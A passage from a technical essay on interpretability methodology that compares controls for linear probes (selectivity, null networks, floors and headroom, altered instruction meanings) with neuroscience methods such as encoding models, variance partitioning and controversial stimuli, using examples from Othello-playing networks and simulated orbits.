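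In Hewitt and Liang's results, control accuracy was 65.2% on ELMo's second layer, 71.2% on its first and 75.7% on an untrained network. They used the difference between the two trained layers to argue that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which would explain why that layer scores slightly higher on parts of speech. Their untrained network was easier to memorise from than the trained one, whereas the random GPT-2 was harder. This may be because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li, Cotterell and Sachan reset all of GPT-2's weights.

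Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole idea of penalising powerful probes. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about the target T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the target T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations R are known. A probe's average prediction loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest average loss gives the closest estimate of it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore see no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it. They also question why probes should be penalised for memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising words.

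If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do, and an ideal probe would reveal nothing about the network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence of their argument and suggest that researchers study how easily a probe can extract the information, although they don't define ease themselves.

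A search over target definitions is already a question of how easily a probe can read each one. A distance, its square and its logarithm all have the same mutual information with the activations, because each determines the others, so mutual information gives no basis for choosing between them. The reason to prefer one is that a restricted probe, such as a linear one, can read it.

Pimentel and colleagues offer a useful alternative to arbitrary labels. They keep the real labels and remove information from the activations. They compared BERT, whose activations depend on context, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. BERT's activations gave a better estimate for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. The gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61 in English and −0.13 bits in Turkish. A true information gain can't be negative here, so the Turkish result shows that the probes were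 imperfect. A part-of-speech probe on BERT can therefore score very well mainly because most words have a usual part of speech.

### Selectivity when the target is flexible

Selectivity is a poor guide to choosing a target. Control accuracy depends on the probe, the layer, the words and the frequencies of the labels. If all the candidate targets have the same number of labels in similar proportions, they have about the same control accuracy. Subtracting it to get selectivity then lowers every score by about the same amount and leaves the ranking largely unchanged.

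A rigged target can also have excellent selectivity. Suppose we choose 45 random directions in the activations and label each word by the direction that gives the largest weighted sum. A linear probe can reproduce these labels perfectly because it also picks the class with the largest weighted sum. If its control accuracy is the same 71.2% as before, its selectivity is 28.8, which is higher than for real parts of speech. The result would be similar for a random network. Selectivity only detects whether a probe can fit arbitrary labels, so it can't rule out a target that was chosen to suit the probe.

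Running the search on arbitrary labels can reveal memorisation. For example, a researcher can give each person a random birth year and try the same powers and logarithms on it. This control can't detect a formula that imitates the network's own arithmetic, because arbitrary labels, like scrambled Othello games, destroy the relationship the formula relies on. The arbitrary mappings that Arora and colleagues used as controls for DAS have the same limitation. Detecting such a formula requires changing the network while keeping the inputs and labels the same.

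### Null networks

A null network is one that lacks the mechanism being tested for. The idea resembles a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons.

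*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests a BERT model with random weights. It takes 300 sentences from film reviews, averages the activations over each sentence, and correlates the leading directions in every layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations have p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe predicts the sentiment better than chance. The probe probably succeeds because random weights still give each word its own vector, and words such as "awful" reveal a lot about a review's sentiment. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not remove this effect.

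The paper then asks whether trained networks do better than random ones. It compares each trained network with 100 random versions in three tasks:

- For sentiment, every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- For the coordinates of places, the small language model Pythia-160m already had an R² of about 0.45 in its word vectors. Passing these through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than that, and by the last layers the difference was clear.

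The probe's accuracy on sentiment is not evidence that BERT encodes anything about sentiment beyond what random processing of the words would give, but it doesn't rule this out either. The last experiment kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the later layers, so it tested what those layers add. To test whether training mattered at all, it would have had to reset the word vectors too.

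Other null networks are useful for narrower questions. Resetting one block of layers shows whether that block is needed, and an early checkpoint shows whether the result depends on later training. The paper also lists random rotations of the activations, but these are useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match and get the same score as on the real network. They make more sense for methods that examine individual neurons.

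For a searched target, the simplest procedure would be to run the search on each null network and compare the winning scores. In Othello, whose turn it is could again give every control a winning score of 100%, as it did with scrambled games. A researcher can avoid this by comparing each candidate with its own usual score:

1. Create B null networks, for example by drawing new random weights.
2. Fit probes for all the candidates on the real network and every null network, using the same layers, settings and data splits.
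3. For each candidate, subtract its average score over all B + 1 networks.
4. On each network, record the candidate with the largest remaining score.
5. The p-value is (1 + the number of null networks that do at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The null networks need no training, so most of the compute goes to refitting the probes. The target "whose turn it is" is no longer a problem, because its score is the same on every network and step 3 reduces it to zero.

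A small p-value shows that the real network differs from the null networks on some candidate, but it doesn't settle what the difference means. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error is the effect of limited data, random seeds and uncorrected comparisons. This includes winning by luck.
- Misspecification means that even the best candidate fits poorly, as with the damped spring.
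- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible candidates fit equally well.
- A mismatch between the measurement and the claim occurs when, for example, someone shows that a probe can read a variable and concludes that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistics deals with the first problem, and null networks deal with much of the last. The film-review example combines these two problems. Null networks can't fix non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems, because distance and squared distance might both beat every random network by a similar margin.

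### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A random network is a vague baseline, because nobody chose what information it passes on. Garg proposes stating the baseline explicitly. The researcher lists some simple inputs and finds how well a good predictor can do with these alone. This is the floor. The ceiling is how well a predictor could do with everything the network received, and the gap between them is the headroom. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

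U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The share of headroom recovered is 0 for a probe at the floor and 1 for a probe at the ceiling. For example, Garg probed scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, for a measure of how precisely each gene's activity can be estimated. The R² was 0.81 in one dataset and 0.57 in another. The floor, which used only how thoroughly each cell had been sequenced, was 0.60 in the first and 0.13 in the second, and the ceiling was 0.97 in both. The probe therefore recovered 57% of the headroom in the first dataset and 52% in the second, a much smaller difference than the one in R².

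Garg applied the same method to Li's Othello network, using 1,000 new games split by game. The simple inputs came in three nested sets, and none involved working out which discs had flipped. The ceiling was exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The linear probe's accuracy was 0.745 for absolute colour (black/white/empty) and 0.986 for relative colour (mine/yours/empty).

| Simple inputs | Floor, absolute | U, absolute | Floor, relative | U, relative |
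|---|---|---|---|---|
| square and move number | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| and the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| and who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

For absolute colour, the linear probe did worse than predicting each disc's colour from who placed it, ignoring all flips. For relative colour, it recovered 92% of the headroom above the strictest floor. The floors for the two definitions are almost the same, so the improvement did not come from the relative labels being easier to predict without the network's activations.

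The strictest floors in the table come from a nonlinear predictor, which may be an unfair comparison for a linear probe. When Garg used linear predictors throughout, absolute colour had a floor of 0.76 and a U of −0.07, while relative colour had a floor of 0.80 and a U of 0.93. Adding the activations to the simple inputs raised accuracy by 18 points for relative colour but not for absolute colour. The two linear floors probably differ because Garg recorded who had placed each disc relative to the player to move. Getting absolute colour from that requires multiplying it by whose turn it is, which a linear predictor can't do. The simple inputs also need to be defined, and the safest choice is to include them in every form that the search allows for the target.

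Floors help prune a list of candidates. Of the seven Othello targets, the strictest set of simple inputs determines three: who placed the disc, whose turn it is, and whether the player to move placed the disc. These three have no headroom, so a perfect score on any of them is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The other four depend on flips and could provide such evidence. Ranking candidates by raw accuracy would favour the first three because they are the easiest to predict.

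But ranking by U exaggerates small differences when the headroom is small. Garg examined published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social class from Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. A simple classifier that counted words and letter sequences in the conversations scored between 0.92 and 0.98. For education, the probe scored 0.96 and the classifier 0.97, a difference of only one point, but U was −0.24 because the headroom was so small. The conversations came from language models playing users with known attributes, which made the attributes easy to identify from the text alone. These data therefore can't show whether Llama-2-Chat has a model of its user.

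The floor set by simple inputs also depends on how much effort went into predicting the target from them. Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes on Llama-2 could predict where places are. Garg found that the letters in the names alone predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.61, while the probes reached 0.88 to 0.91. For places in New York City, the letters reached 0.33, perhaps because many names include a borough or a street number. The probes scored 0.22 in the smaller model and 0.36 in the larger, so they provide no good evidence of a map of the city. A better predictor could raise either floor, so researchers should choose the simple inputs before seeing the probe scores and work hard to predict the target from them.

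Floors don't remove the need to test on null networks. A target rigged from random directions in the activations may be hard to predict from simple inputs, but a linear probe will still read it perfectly, giving a U of 1. Repeating the search on a random network would reveal that the target is rigged.

### Changing the meaning of the target

A network might store only a record of its input, with the probe learning to compute the target from that record. Random labels are a poor test of this because no rule connects them to the record. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) devised a control that changes the rule for deriving labels from the record while keeping the record the same.

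Jin and Rinard trained a language model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs for a robot on an 8×8 grid. Five instructions let the robot move, turn left or right, and pick up or put down markers. Before each program, the training text showed five examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but it never included the states in between. Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the model's activations as it wrote new programs, to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each instruction. The activations might have encoded only the list of instructions, and the probe might have learned to execute them itself.

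To test this, they took these steps:

1. Keep the programs and the activations, but give the instructions new meanings. In one version, left and right swap. In another, all five instructions change, so that "turn right" means "move", for example.
2. Run the same programs under the new meanings to get new positions and directions.
3. Train a new probe to predict these from the original activations.

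If the activations are just a list of instructions, the new probe should do as well as the old one. If they contain the robot's actual state, the new probe has to compute the new state from that one and should do worse. The table gives the geometric mean of the accuracies for the three properties.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
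| one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse under the new meanings. The drop was largest for the linear probe when left and right were swapped, as expected if a stronger probe can translate between the two sets of meanings. Early in training, when the model kept writing the same few programs, the probes scored well under both sets, so the control correctly gave no evidence of real understanding at that stage.

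The larger drop in the last column is weaker evidence than the smaller drops, of 1.7 to 5.9 points, from swapping left and right. Under the real meanings, two of the five instructions only handle markers and don't change the robot's position or direction. After all the meanings change, four of the five turn the robot and the other moves it. There is more to keep track of, so a probe working from a plain list of instructions would probably also do worse. Swapping left and right doesn't add this difficulty. Jin and Rinard require that a new rule only reassign the existing meanings and preserve the way instructions combine, but the new rule should also be about as hard to follow as the old one.

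For Othello, a researcher could replay the same moves under a different rule for flipping discs, then run the seven-target search on the resulting boards. The new rule should flip about as many discs as the real one, about as often. If some target scored nearly as well on these boards as relative colour does on the real ones, the probe itself could be computing the flips from a record of the moves.

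## Comparing rival targets that all score well

Several targets, such as distance and squared distance, may each beat every control, so the controls alone can't show which one the model represents. Neuroscientists have had this problem for decades. When a brain area's activity varies with several quantities at once, they have to work out which of them the area represents.

### Hand direction or muscles?

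The primary motor cortex is the strip of brain that sends commands through the spinal cord to the muscles. In the early 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from this area while monkeys reached from a central point to surrounding targets. Each neuron fired most for one direction of movement. According to the review *Towards a circuit mechanism for movement tuning in motor cortex*, a linear transformation of many neurons' activity predicts the direction and speed of the arm. Other researchers looked for neurons whose firing correlated with other variables and found nearly every kind, including neurons for muscle force, joint angles, acceleration and target position.

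Geometry makes much of this unavoidable. Let q be any quantity that depends smoothly on where the hand is, such as the length of a muscle. If the hand moves with velocity v, then q changes at the rate

g·v = |g||v| cos θ,

where g is the gradient of q, which points the way q increases fastest, and θ is the angle between g and v. A neuron that tracks how fast one muscle is shortening will therefore fire most for one direction of the hand and less for others, exactly as if it represented hand direction. Near one point g hardly changes. For an arm with two joints moving over a table, the joint velocities are then a fixed invertible matrix times the hand velocity, and a linear probe that reads one perfectly also reads the other perfectly.

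Muscles add another complication. A muscle that is already short, or is shortening quickly, produces less force for the same command, so the command has to make up the difference. In a simple model of the arm,

command = external force + m × acceleration + b × velocity + k × position.

Reasonable values for a human arm are a mass m of 1 kg, damping b of 10 N·s/m and stiffness k of 50 N/m. In a smooth 10 cm reach lasting half a second, the velocity term peaks at about 3.8 N and the acceleration term at about 2.3 N. Neurons that only drive muscles would therefore seem to represent velocity more than force.

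Ranking candidates by fit, the usual method, can favor a variable that played no part in generating the data. In one set of recordings, a regression on target direction alone fitted better than position, velocity or acceleration for 47% of neurons. But the same analysis labelled 43% of 290 simulated neurons as direction neurons, although all of them followed the muscle model and none had a term for direction. Direction fitted well because it resembled a mixture of the other three variables. The researchers who had made the recordings replied that their figure fell only to 43% when they stopped taking the square root of the firing rates, the step the criticism had blamed. That doesn't validate the method, because nobody knows the right answer for real neurons. On simulated neurons, where the right answer was zero, the analysis without square roots still labelled 26% as direction neurons.

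An experiment can separate the candidates by making them vary independently. When monkeys push against a force without moving, their neurons can show similar tuning to when they move, which is evidence against movement itself as the target. Changing arm posture can also alter a neuron's tuning. *Muscle and movement representations in the primary motor cortex* (1999) describes a wrist task that separated muscle activity, direction at the joint and direction in space. Lifting the hand with the palm up uses the opposite muscles from lifting it with the palm down. Of 88 neurons, 28 behaved like muscles, and 44 followed the direction in space regardless of muscle activity.

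Even this didn't settle what the area as a whole controls, because posture also changed how strongly many of the "spatial" neurons fired. Suppose two neurons drive one muscle, and their preferred directions are 0° and 90°. If they contribute equally, the muscle's preferred direction is 45°. If a new posture cuts the second neuron's contribution to 27% of the first's, the muscle's preferred direction shifts to 15°, though neither neuron's preferred direction has changed. A population can therefore carry muscle commands even if its neurons look spatial.

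*From the motor cortex to the movement and back again*, a modelling paper from 2017, still describes the origin of directional tuning as a subject of debate. *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*, a review from 2022, describes a shift away from asking which movement parameter the motor cortex represents. Similarly, a probed model may represent none of the candidate targets and, as with the damped spring, you can't discover this by ranking them.

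### Encoding models

Neuroscientists call a linear probe a decoding model, which predicts features of a stimulus from brain activity. *Unsupervised Feature Learning Improves Prediction of Human Brain Activity* explains that an encoding model predicts brain activity from features of the stimulus. These features form a feature space, a set of variables that expresses one hypothesis about what a brain area represents. For photographs, one feature space might list the objects in each picture and another how far away they are. The researcher fits a linear regression from the features to each brain response and scores its predictions on new stimuli.

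Rival feature spaces are easier to compare when they all explain the same response. If two of them each explain 30% of its variance, one can check whether it is the same 30%. By contrast, if probes predict force and the orbit each with an R² of 0.9, the two scores are shares of the variance in different quantities.

The two directions can give very different numbers. If a layer has 512 uncorrelated activations of equal variance and one of them stores A, a probe reads A with an R² of 1, but A explains only 0.2% of the variance in the layer. Kantamneni and colleagues' reversed probes for the spring were encoding models, and they showed that the candidates explained little of the variance in the damped network.

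Encoding models still require choosing a definition. For example, if an Othello activation stores mine/yours, a feature space that contains colour and turn but not their product explains none of the activation's variance.

### Unique and shared variance

Variance partitioning measures how far two feature spaces explain the same part of a response. The researcher fits three regressions, one with space A, one with space B and one with both. Suppose their R² values on held-out data are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.33. Then:

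- A explains 0.33 − 0.28 = 0.05 that B doesn't.
- B explains 0.33 − 0.30 = 0.03 that A doesn't.
- They share 0.30 + 0.28 − 0.33 = 0.25.

Judged by the single scores, A wins. But five-sixths of what A explains, B explains too, so the data hardly favour either.

Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, found roughly this in three brain areas that respond strongly to scenes. Earlier studies had argued for three different accounts of these areas, often using pictures chosen to vary the feature that the study favoured. Lescroart and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain called voxels, while four people looked at 1,386 photographs. They compared three feature spaces:

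- nine numbers for the amount of coarse and fine detail at each orientation (Fourier power)
- five categories for the distance to the main objects, from under two feet to over 100
- 19 labels for what was in the picture, such as sky, furniture or a building

All three spaces predicted responses to 126 new photographs well. The object labels did slightly better in two of the areas and tied with distance in the third, and only they explained variance that the other two spaces did not. Most of the variance explained by any one space was shared by all three. Lescroart and colleagues concluded that there was no good basis for preferring one account. That seems right to me, given how much the rankings varied between the four people, though the data slightly favour object labels.

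The features overlap because photographs of distant scenes tend to include sky and a thin horizontal horizon. The correlation between features in different spaces averaged only 0.11, but it was higher among the features that mattered. For example, the label "sky" had a correlation of 0.39 with one of the distant categories. When Lescroart and colleagues simulated voxels, the partition found unique variance for each space if the feature weights were partly random, but mostly shared variance if the weights came from the real voxels. A low average correlation between two candidates therefore doesn't guarantee that we can distinguish them with the data.

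Variance partitioning can also reveal that a target scores well only because it correlates with another. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the object model gave fruit and vegetables a large weight, though nobody thinks V1 represents fruit. Only Fourier power explained any variance there that the other models didn't.

Unique variance can also mislead. Let u and v be independent with equal variance, and let the response be v. If A is u and B is u + v, then A alone has an R² of 0, B alone has 0.5, and together they have 1. The unique share of A is 0.5, even though A is independent of the response, because the regression uses A to subtract u from B. The shared variance is −0.5, and a negative value is a reason to check the regression weights.

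### More than two or three rivals

Variance partitioning with m feature spaces needs 2^m − 1 regressions and produces as many numbers, which is seven for three spaces and over four million for 22. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that can be used with more feature spaces.

Ordinary ridge regression minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a larger λ pushes the weights closer to zero. The right λ depends on how many features a space has, how correlated they are and how well they predict. Banded ridge regression fits all the spaces together but gives each its own penalty, minimising

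‖y − ΣXᵢbᵢ‖² + Σλᵢ‖bᵢ‖²,

where y is the response, Xᵢ holds the features of space i and bᵢ their weights. Cross-validation chooses the penalties. If a space doesn't help, its λ becomes very large and the space in effect drops out.

In an earlier experiment with films, a feature space for objects and actions predicted activity even in low-level visual areas, because objects and actions on the screen correlate with motion. When a banded model also included motion, its predictions relied only on motion in those areas, only on objects and actions in areas that respond to meaning, and on both in the areas between. Dupré la Tour and colleagues then fitted 22 feature spaces to 85,483 voxels from one person watching short films. Fitting the spaces jointly predicted new data better than picking the best single space for each voxel.

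To divide up the credit, they give each space a share of the total R²:

share of space i = Σ ŷᵢ(2y − ŷ) / Σy²

where ŷ is the whole prediction, ŷᵢ is the part that comes from space i, the sums run over time and y has a mean of zero. The shares always add up to the total, but they can be negative. If the response is v and the two features are u − v and 2v − u, adding the features predicts it perfectly, and their shares are −1 and 2.

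Banded ridge is less useful for telling which of two nearly identical feature spaces a network stores. If the two are identical, it may keep either or both, depending on factors such as where the optimisation started. If one is slightly better, it may keep that one and drop the other, which makes a small advantage look large. I'd also report the close rivals' separate scores.

Forward selection builds the model up one variable at a time:

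1. Fit each variable alone and score it by cross-validation.
2. Keep the best one.
3. Add each remaining variable in turn, and keep the one that improves the cross-validated score most.
4. Stop when the improvement is no longer significant across the held-out parts of the data.

For 22 variables, this takes at most 253 models instead of four million. It suits areas where one neuron responds to several things. Mallory, Hardcastle and colleagues (2021) report in *Mouse entorhinal cortex encodes a diverse repertoire of self-motion signals* that neurons in part of the navigation system combine signals about head and eye movements with other cues, so looking for a single variable per neuron would be a mistake.

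The order of selection can depend on luck. In the example above, A enters first with 0.30, and B then adds only 0.03 and may not enter. A slightly different sample could reverse their order. Repeating the selection on resampled data shows how often each variable is selected. Forward selection also misses variables that help only in combination. If an activation stores the product of colour and turn, and the candidates are colour and turn separately, forward selection stops before choosing either.

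### How much there is to explain

An R² of 0.30 may be excellent for a voxel, because a brain never responds to the same picture in quite the same way twice. The noise ceiling is the share of the variance that a perfect model could predict. Researchers estimate it by repeating the stimuli. If the part of the response that repeats has variance S, and each presentation adds independent noise with variance N, the ceiling for the average of n presentations is

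S / (S + N/n).

With S = 1 and N = 3, the ceiling is 0.25 for a single presentation and 0.80 for the average of 12 presentations. Lescroart and colleagues showed each test photograph 12 times.

Dividing by the ceiling doesn't change which target wins for a given voxel, since all the rivals have the same ceiling. It does show whether the winner is any good. If the best of three spaces explains 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.32, there is little left to find. If the ceiling is 0.80, all three miss most of the response and the right account may be a fourth. The correction breaks down when the ceiling is tiny. A chance correlation of 0.07 in a voxel with a ceiling of 0.0001 becomes a corrected correlation of 7, which is impossible, so Lescroart and colleagues dropped every voxel with a ceiling below 0.04. (Garg's ceiling for probes is about something else, namely how well the input determines the target.)

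### Choosing where to look

A comparison between rival targets can be unfair if the researcher uses one of them to decide where to probe. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call an analysis circular when it uses the same data to select voxels or neurons and to measure an effect in them, and the measure isn't independent of the selection. They read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. At least 57 contained such an analysis, though many of those papers' main claims may not have depended on it.

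One of their demonstrations compares two targets. They simulated a block of brain that was equally active in conditions A and B and silent in C and D, and added noise. They selected the voxels that were significantly more active in A than in D, properly correcting for multiple comparisons, then compared A with B in those voxels. A was significantly stronger than B at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations. Voxels at the edge of the block had been selected partly because noise had raised their response to A.

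Comparing two targets at the layer or attention heads where probes read one of them best puts the other at a disadvantage. It's fairer to pick the best layer for each target on the selection data, then compare the two on fresh data.

Another example from Kriegeskorte and colleagues shows that splitting the data for the probe isn't enough. Subjects saw pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was alive or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to choose voxels whose responses differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the judgement with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they chose the voxels without the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the judgement and to about 75% for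 the kind of object, which was still significant.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a broader kind of circularity, in which researchers present something already known as a discovery. He estimates that it has affected more than three thousand studies in a decade. He proposes building the known facts into a benchmark model and testing whether the new idea adds anything. In terms of variance partitioning, the known facts are B, and a new target A needs to explain variance that B does not.

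### Inputs on which the rivals disagree

If two targets nearly always agree, more data of the same kind hardly helps to tell them apart. Suppose A and B are yes-or-no targets, each true half the time, and they agree on 95% of ordinary inputs. If a layer stores only B, a probe for A still scores 95%. If the researcher builds a set in which all four combinations of A and B are equally common, a probe for A trained and tested on that set falls to 50%, while a probe for B still scores 100%.

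Othello games happen to provide such a set, since "black" and "mine" disagree whenever white is to move, but there is no such set for distance and squared distance. This is a large part of why the Othello comparison was so clear.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, had a computer create inputs of this kind to compare networks as models of human vision. They took nine models that classify handwritten digits, most of which were nearly perfect on ordinary test images and so mostly agreed there. For two models and two digits, say 7 and 3, they scored an image by the smallest of four numbers:

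- the probability that model 1 gives to a 7
- 1 minus the probability that model 1 gives to a 3
- the probability that model 2 gives to a 3
- 1 minus the probability that model 2 gives to a 7

The computer started from random noise and adjusted the image step by step to raise a score. The score is high only if one model confidently classifies the image as a 7 and not a 3, while the other confidently does the reverse. When that happens, at least one model's classification must differ from what people see.

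Thirty people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. The model that best predicted their ratings overall learns what images of each digit look like, instead of only learning to tell the digits apart. On the ordinary digits alone, it did worse than models that only learn to tell them apart. An experiment with small colour photographs also had different winners on the whole set and on the ordinary pictures, so the ranking depended on the inputs. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did.

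Similar doubts apply to the "brain scores" that researchers use to compare artificial networks with brains. A brain score measures how well a regression on a layer's activations predicts brain responses. Critics object that networks with very different designs can get similar scores. This is likely with regression, because ordinary least squares gives two networks exactly the same score if one's activations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. A layer with thousands of activations can also approximate many feature spaces at once. Golan and colleagues still consider natural images a necessary test of any vision model, but not a sufficient one.

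People saw nothing recognizable in many of the images designed to make two digit classifiers disagree, and results on such unusual inputs may not carry over to ordinary ones. Lescroart and colleagues warn about this problem in brain studies, because brains respond nonlinearly, and the same applies to networks. They recommend natural pictures chosen so that the rival features are less correlated but still vary over their usual range.

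### What is different in an artificial network

An artificial network normally gives the same activations every time it gets the same input, so the noise ceiling is 1. If a target leaves 6% of an activation's variance unexplained, the target is wrong or incomplete.

The lack of noise also makes tiny amounts of unique variance easy to detect, which can mislead researchers. Suppose an activation stores r², with r spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the researcher has listed only r and r³ as candidates. Alone, r explains 0.938 of the variance and r³ explains 0.972. Together they explain 0.998. The unique variance is therefore 0.026 for r and 0.061 for r³, and with enough data both will be highly significant. The network stores neither variable, but the researcher could easily conclude from these results that it stores both.

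Encoding scores also depend on the scale of the activations, which is often arbitrary. Suppose one activation stores A, another stores B, and the two have equal variance, so A explains half of the total. If we multiply the first activation by 10 and divide the weights that read it by 10, the network's output is unchanged, but A now explains 99% of the variance. An unpenalised linear probe gives the same score before and after the rescaling.

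A version of variance partitioning that works in the direction of the probe avoids this. Predict target B from target A by linear regression, subtract the prediction, and train a probe on what is left. Then do the same with A and B exchanged. For r and r², with r again between 0 and 1, the R² values would be:

| The layer stores | r², after removing r | r, after removing r² |
|---|---|---|
| only r | 0 | 0.06 |
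| only r² | 0.06 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

For a layer that stores only r², the ordinary probe scores are 1.00 and 0.94, which are easy to confuse when the probe is imperfect. Here, the wrong target has nothing left that the probe can read. Noise in a brain recording could easily hide a difference between 0 and 0.06, but a few thousand independent inputs to a network are enough to detect it, provided the probe has few activations to overfit.

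A program that simulates orbits or board games can also generate data easily, and it can often make the rival targets vary independently. It can't when the rivals are the same by definition, as force and 1/r² were in the simulated orbits. Separating those two would require simulations with suns of different masses. For language models, the researcher has to find or write texts in which the usual correlations between rivals don't hold, as Lescroart and colleagues suggest for pictures.

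Large layers may still fall in the last row of the table, because hundreds of activations can encode r, r² and much else in a form that a linear probe can read. Better probing won't decide between the rivals in that case, but the researcher can change the activations in the way each rival hypothesis predicts and see which change has the predicted effect on the output. This test is harder in neuroscience, where researchers can stimulate or silence neurons but can rarely set thousands of them to chosen values.

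## Testing the chosen target on new conditions and by intervention

A definition chosen by a search may be right only under the conditions used in the search. Held-out examples drawn at random share those conditions, so any correlation that made a wrong definition look right during the search will do so again on the held-out examples.

Suppose a network trained on many kinds of orbit stores a planet's speed, and a researcher probes it for functions of the planet's distance from the sun, r, using only circular orbits. In units where the gravitational constant times the sun's mass is 1, speed on a circular orbit is 1/√r, so a probe for 1/√r gets an R² of 1 on every held-out circular orbit. On an ellipse, speed also depends on the size of the orbit. If the planet's greatest distance is three times its smallest, the probe's output is 22% higher than 1/√r at the closest point and 29% lower at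 the farthest. Testing on a few elliptical orbits would therefore reveal a mistake that more circular orbits could not.

The probe's weights should stay fixed in such a test, as well as the definition. A probe refitted on ellipses might find 1/√r in other activations and hide the failure. (The held-out parameterization test needed new weights because it moved to new variables, but here the variable is the same.)

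### Choosing the new conditions

The most useful test conditions are those where rival definitions of the target give different values. In simple sentences, the subject is often the last noun before the verb, so a probe for "the subject is plural" may be detecting whether the last noun is plural. In a template such as "The authors near the senator", the subject is plural but the last noun is singular. Similarly, if every sequence in a dataset has 40 steps, the number of steps left is always 40 minus the number taken. A linear probe can then predict the steps left perfectly from a network that only counts steps and doesn't represent when the sequence will end. Testing the probe on sequences of other lengths would reveal this.

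In Othello, a natural new condition is the other player's turn. Suppose a researcher fits a probe for black and white discs on black's turns only, then applies it unchanged on white's turns. If the network stores absolute colour, accuracy on occupied squares should stay near 100%. If the network stores "mine" and "yours", accuracy should fall to near 0%, because the probe has learned to label "mine" as black. Testing on more positions from black's turns would not distinguish the two codes, since accuracy would be near 100% for both.

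Nanda ran nearly this test. He took the probe fitted on black's turns, swapped its two colours and applied it to white's turns, using about 5,000 moves from 100 games. The swapped probe worked fairly well, though less well on the corners. Where it labels discs correctly, the original probe would label them wrongly, which is the reversal we would expect if the network encodes colour relative to the player whose turn it is. He left out the first and last five moves of each game because the network behaved oddly there, so the result may not extend to them.

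Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. From about move 30, it also became more common for the network to get the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that the network uses shortcuts, since an empty square is more likely to be a legal move late in the game.

A condition that is new to the network as well as to the search is harder to interpret, because the network may stop representing the variable. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once, including one network on ordinary Othello and DelFlank, in which players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. Some sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Such sequences are extremely rare in DelFlank. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19 are still legal in Othello at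 move 10, and at most about one is still legal after move 12.

On these rare sequences, a probe for the DelFlank board was right only about 67% of the time at layer 5, although it was accurate on ordinary DelFlank games. A probe for the Othello board was right about 99% of the time. The definition of the DelFlank board was still correct, but the network was apparently processing the sequences as Othello games. Pushing the activations at layer 2 towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy from 67% to 77%.

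### Editing the variable

A probe can pass all these tests by reading information that the network never uses. An intervention tests for use by changing the variable inside the network. Swapping values between two inputs, as in DAS, is one way to do this, but a researcher who already has a probe can also edit the activations directly:

1. Pick an input and a change to the variable, such as turning one disc from yours to mine.
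2. Use the definition to work out which outputs should change and which should stay the same. In Othello, these are the legal moves on the altered board.
3. Push the activations along the probe's direction for the new value.
4. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the prediction.

Nanda and colleagues intervened by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at every layer. They used 1,000 test cases, each with a partial game and an altered board. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's N highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. The baseline is the same count with no edit, when the network is still predicting moves for the original board.

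The table compares these results with those from Li and colleagues' method, which used repeated gradient descent to change the activations until a nonlinear probe's output matched the desired board. It gives the average number of errors per case.

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| switch a disc between mine and yours | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
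| erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

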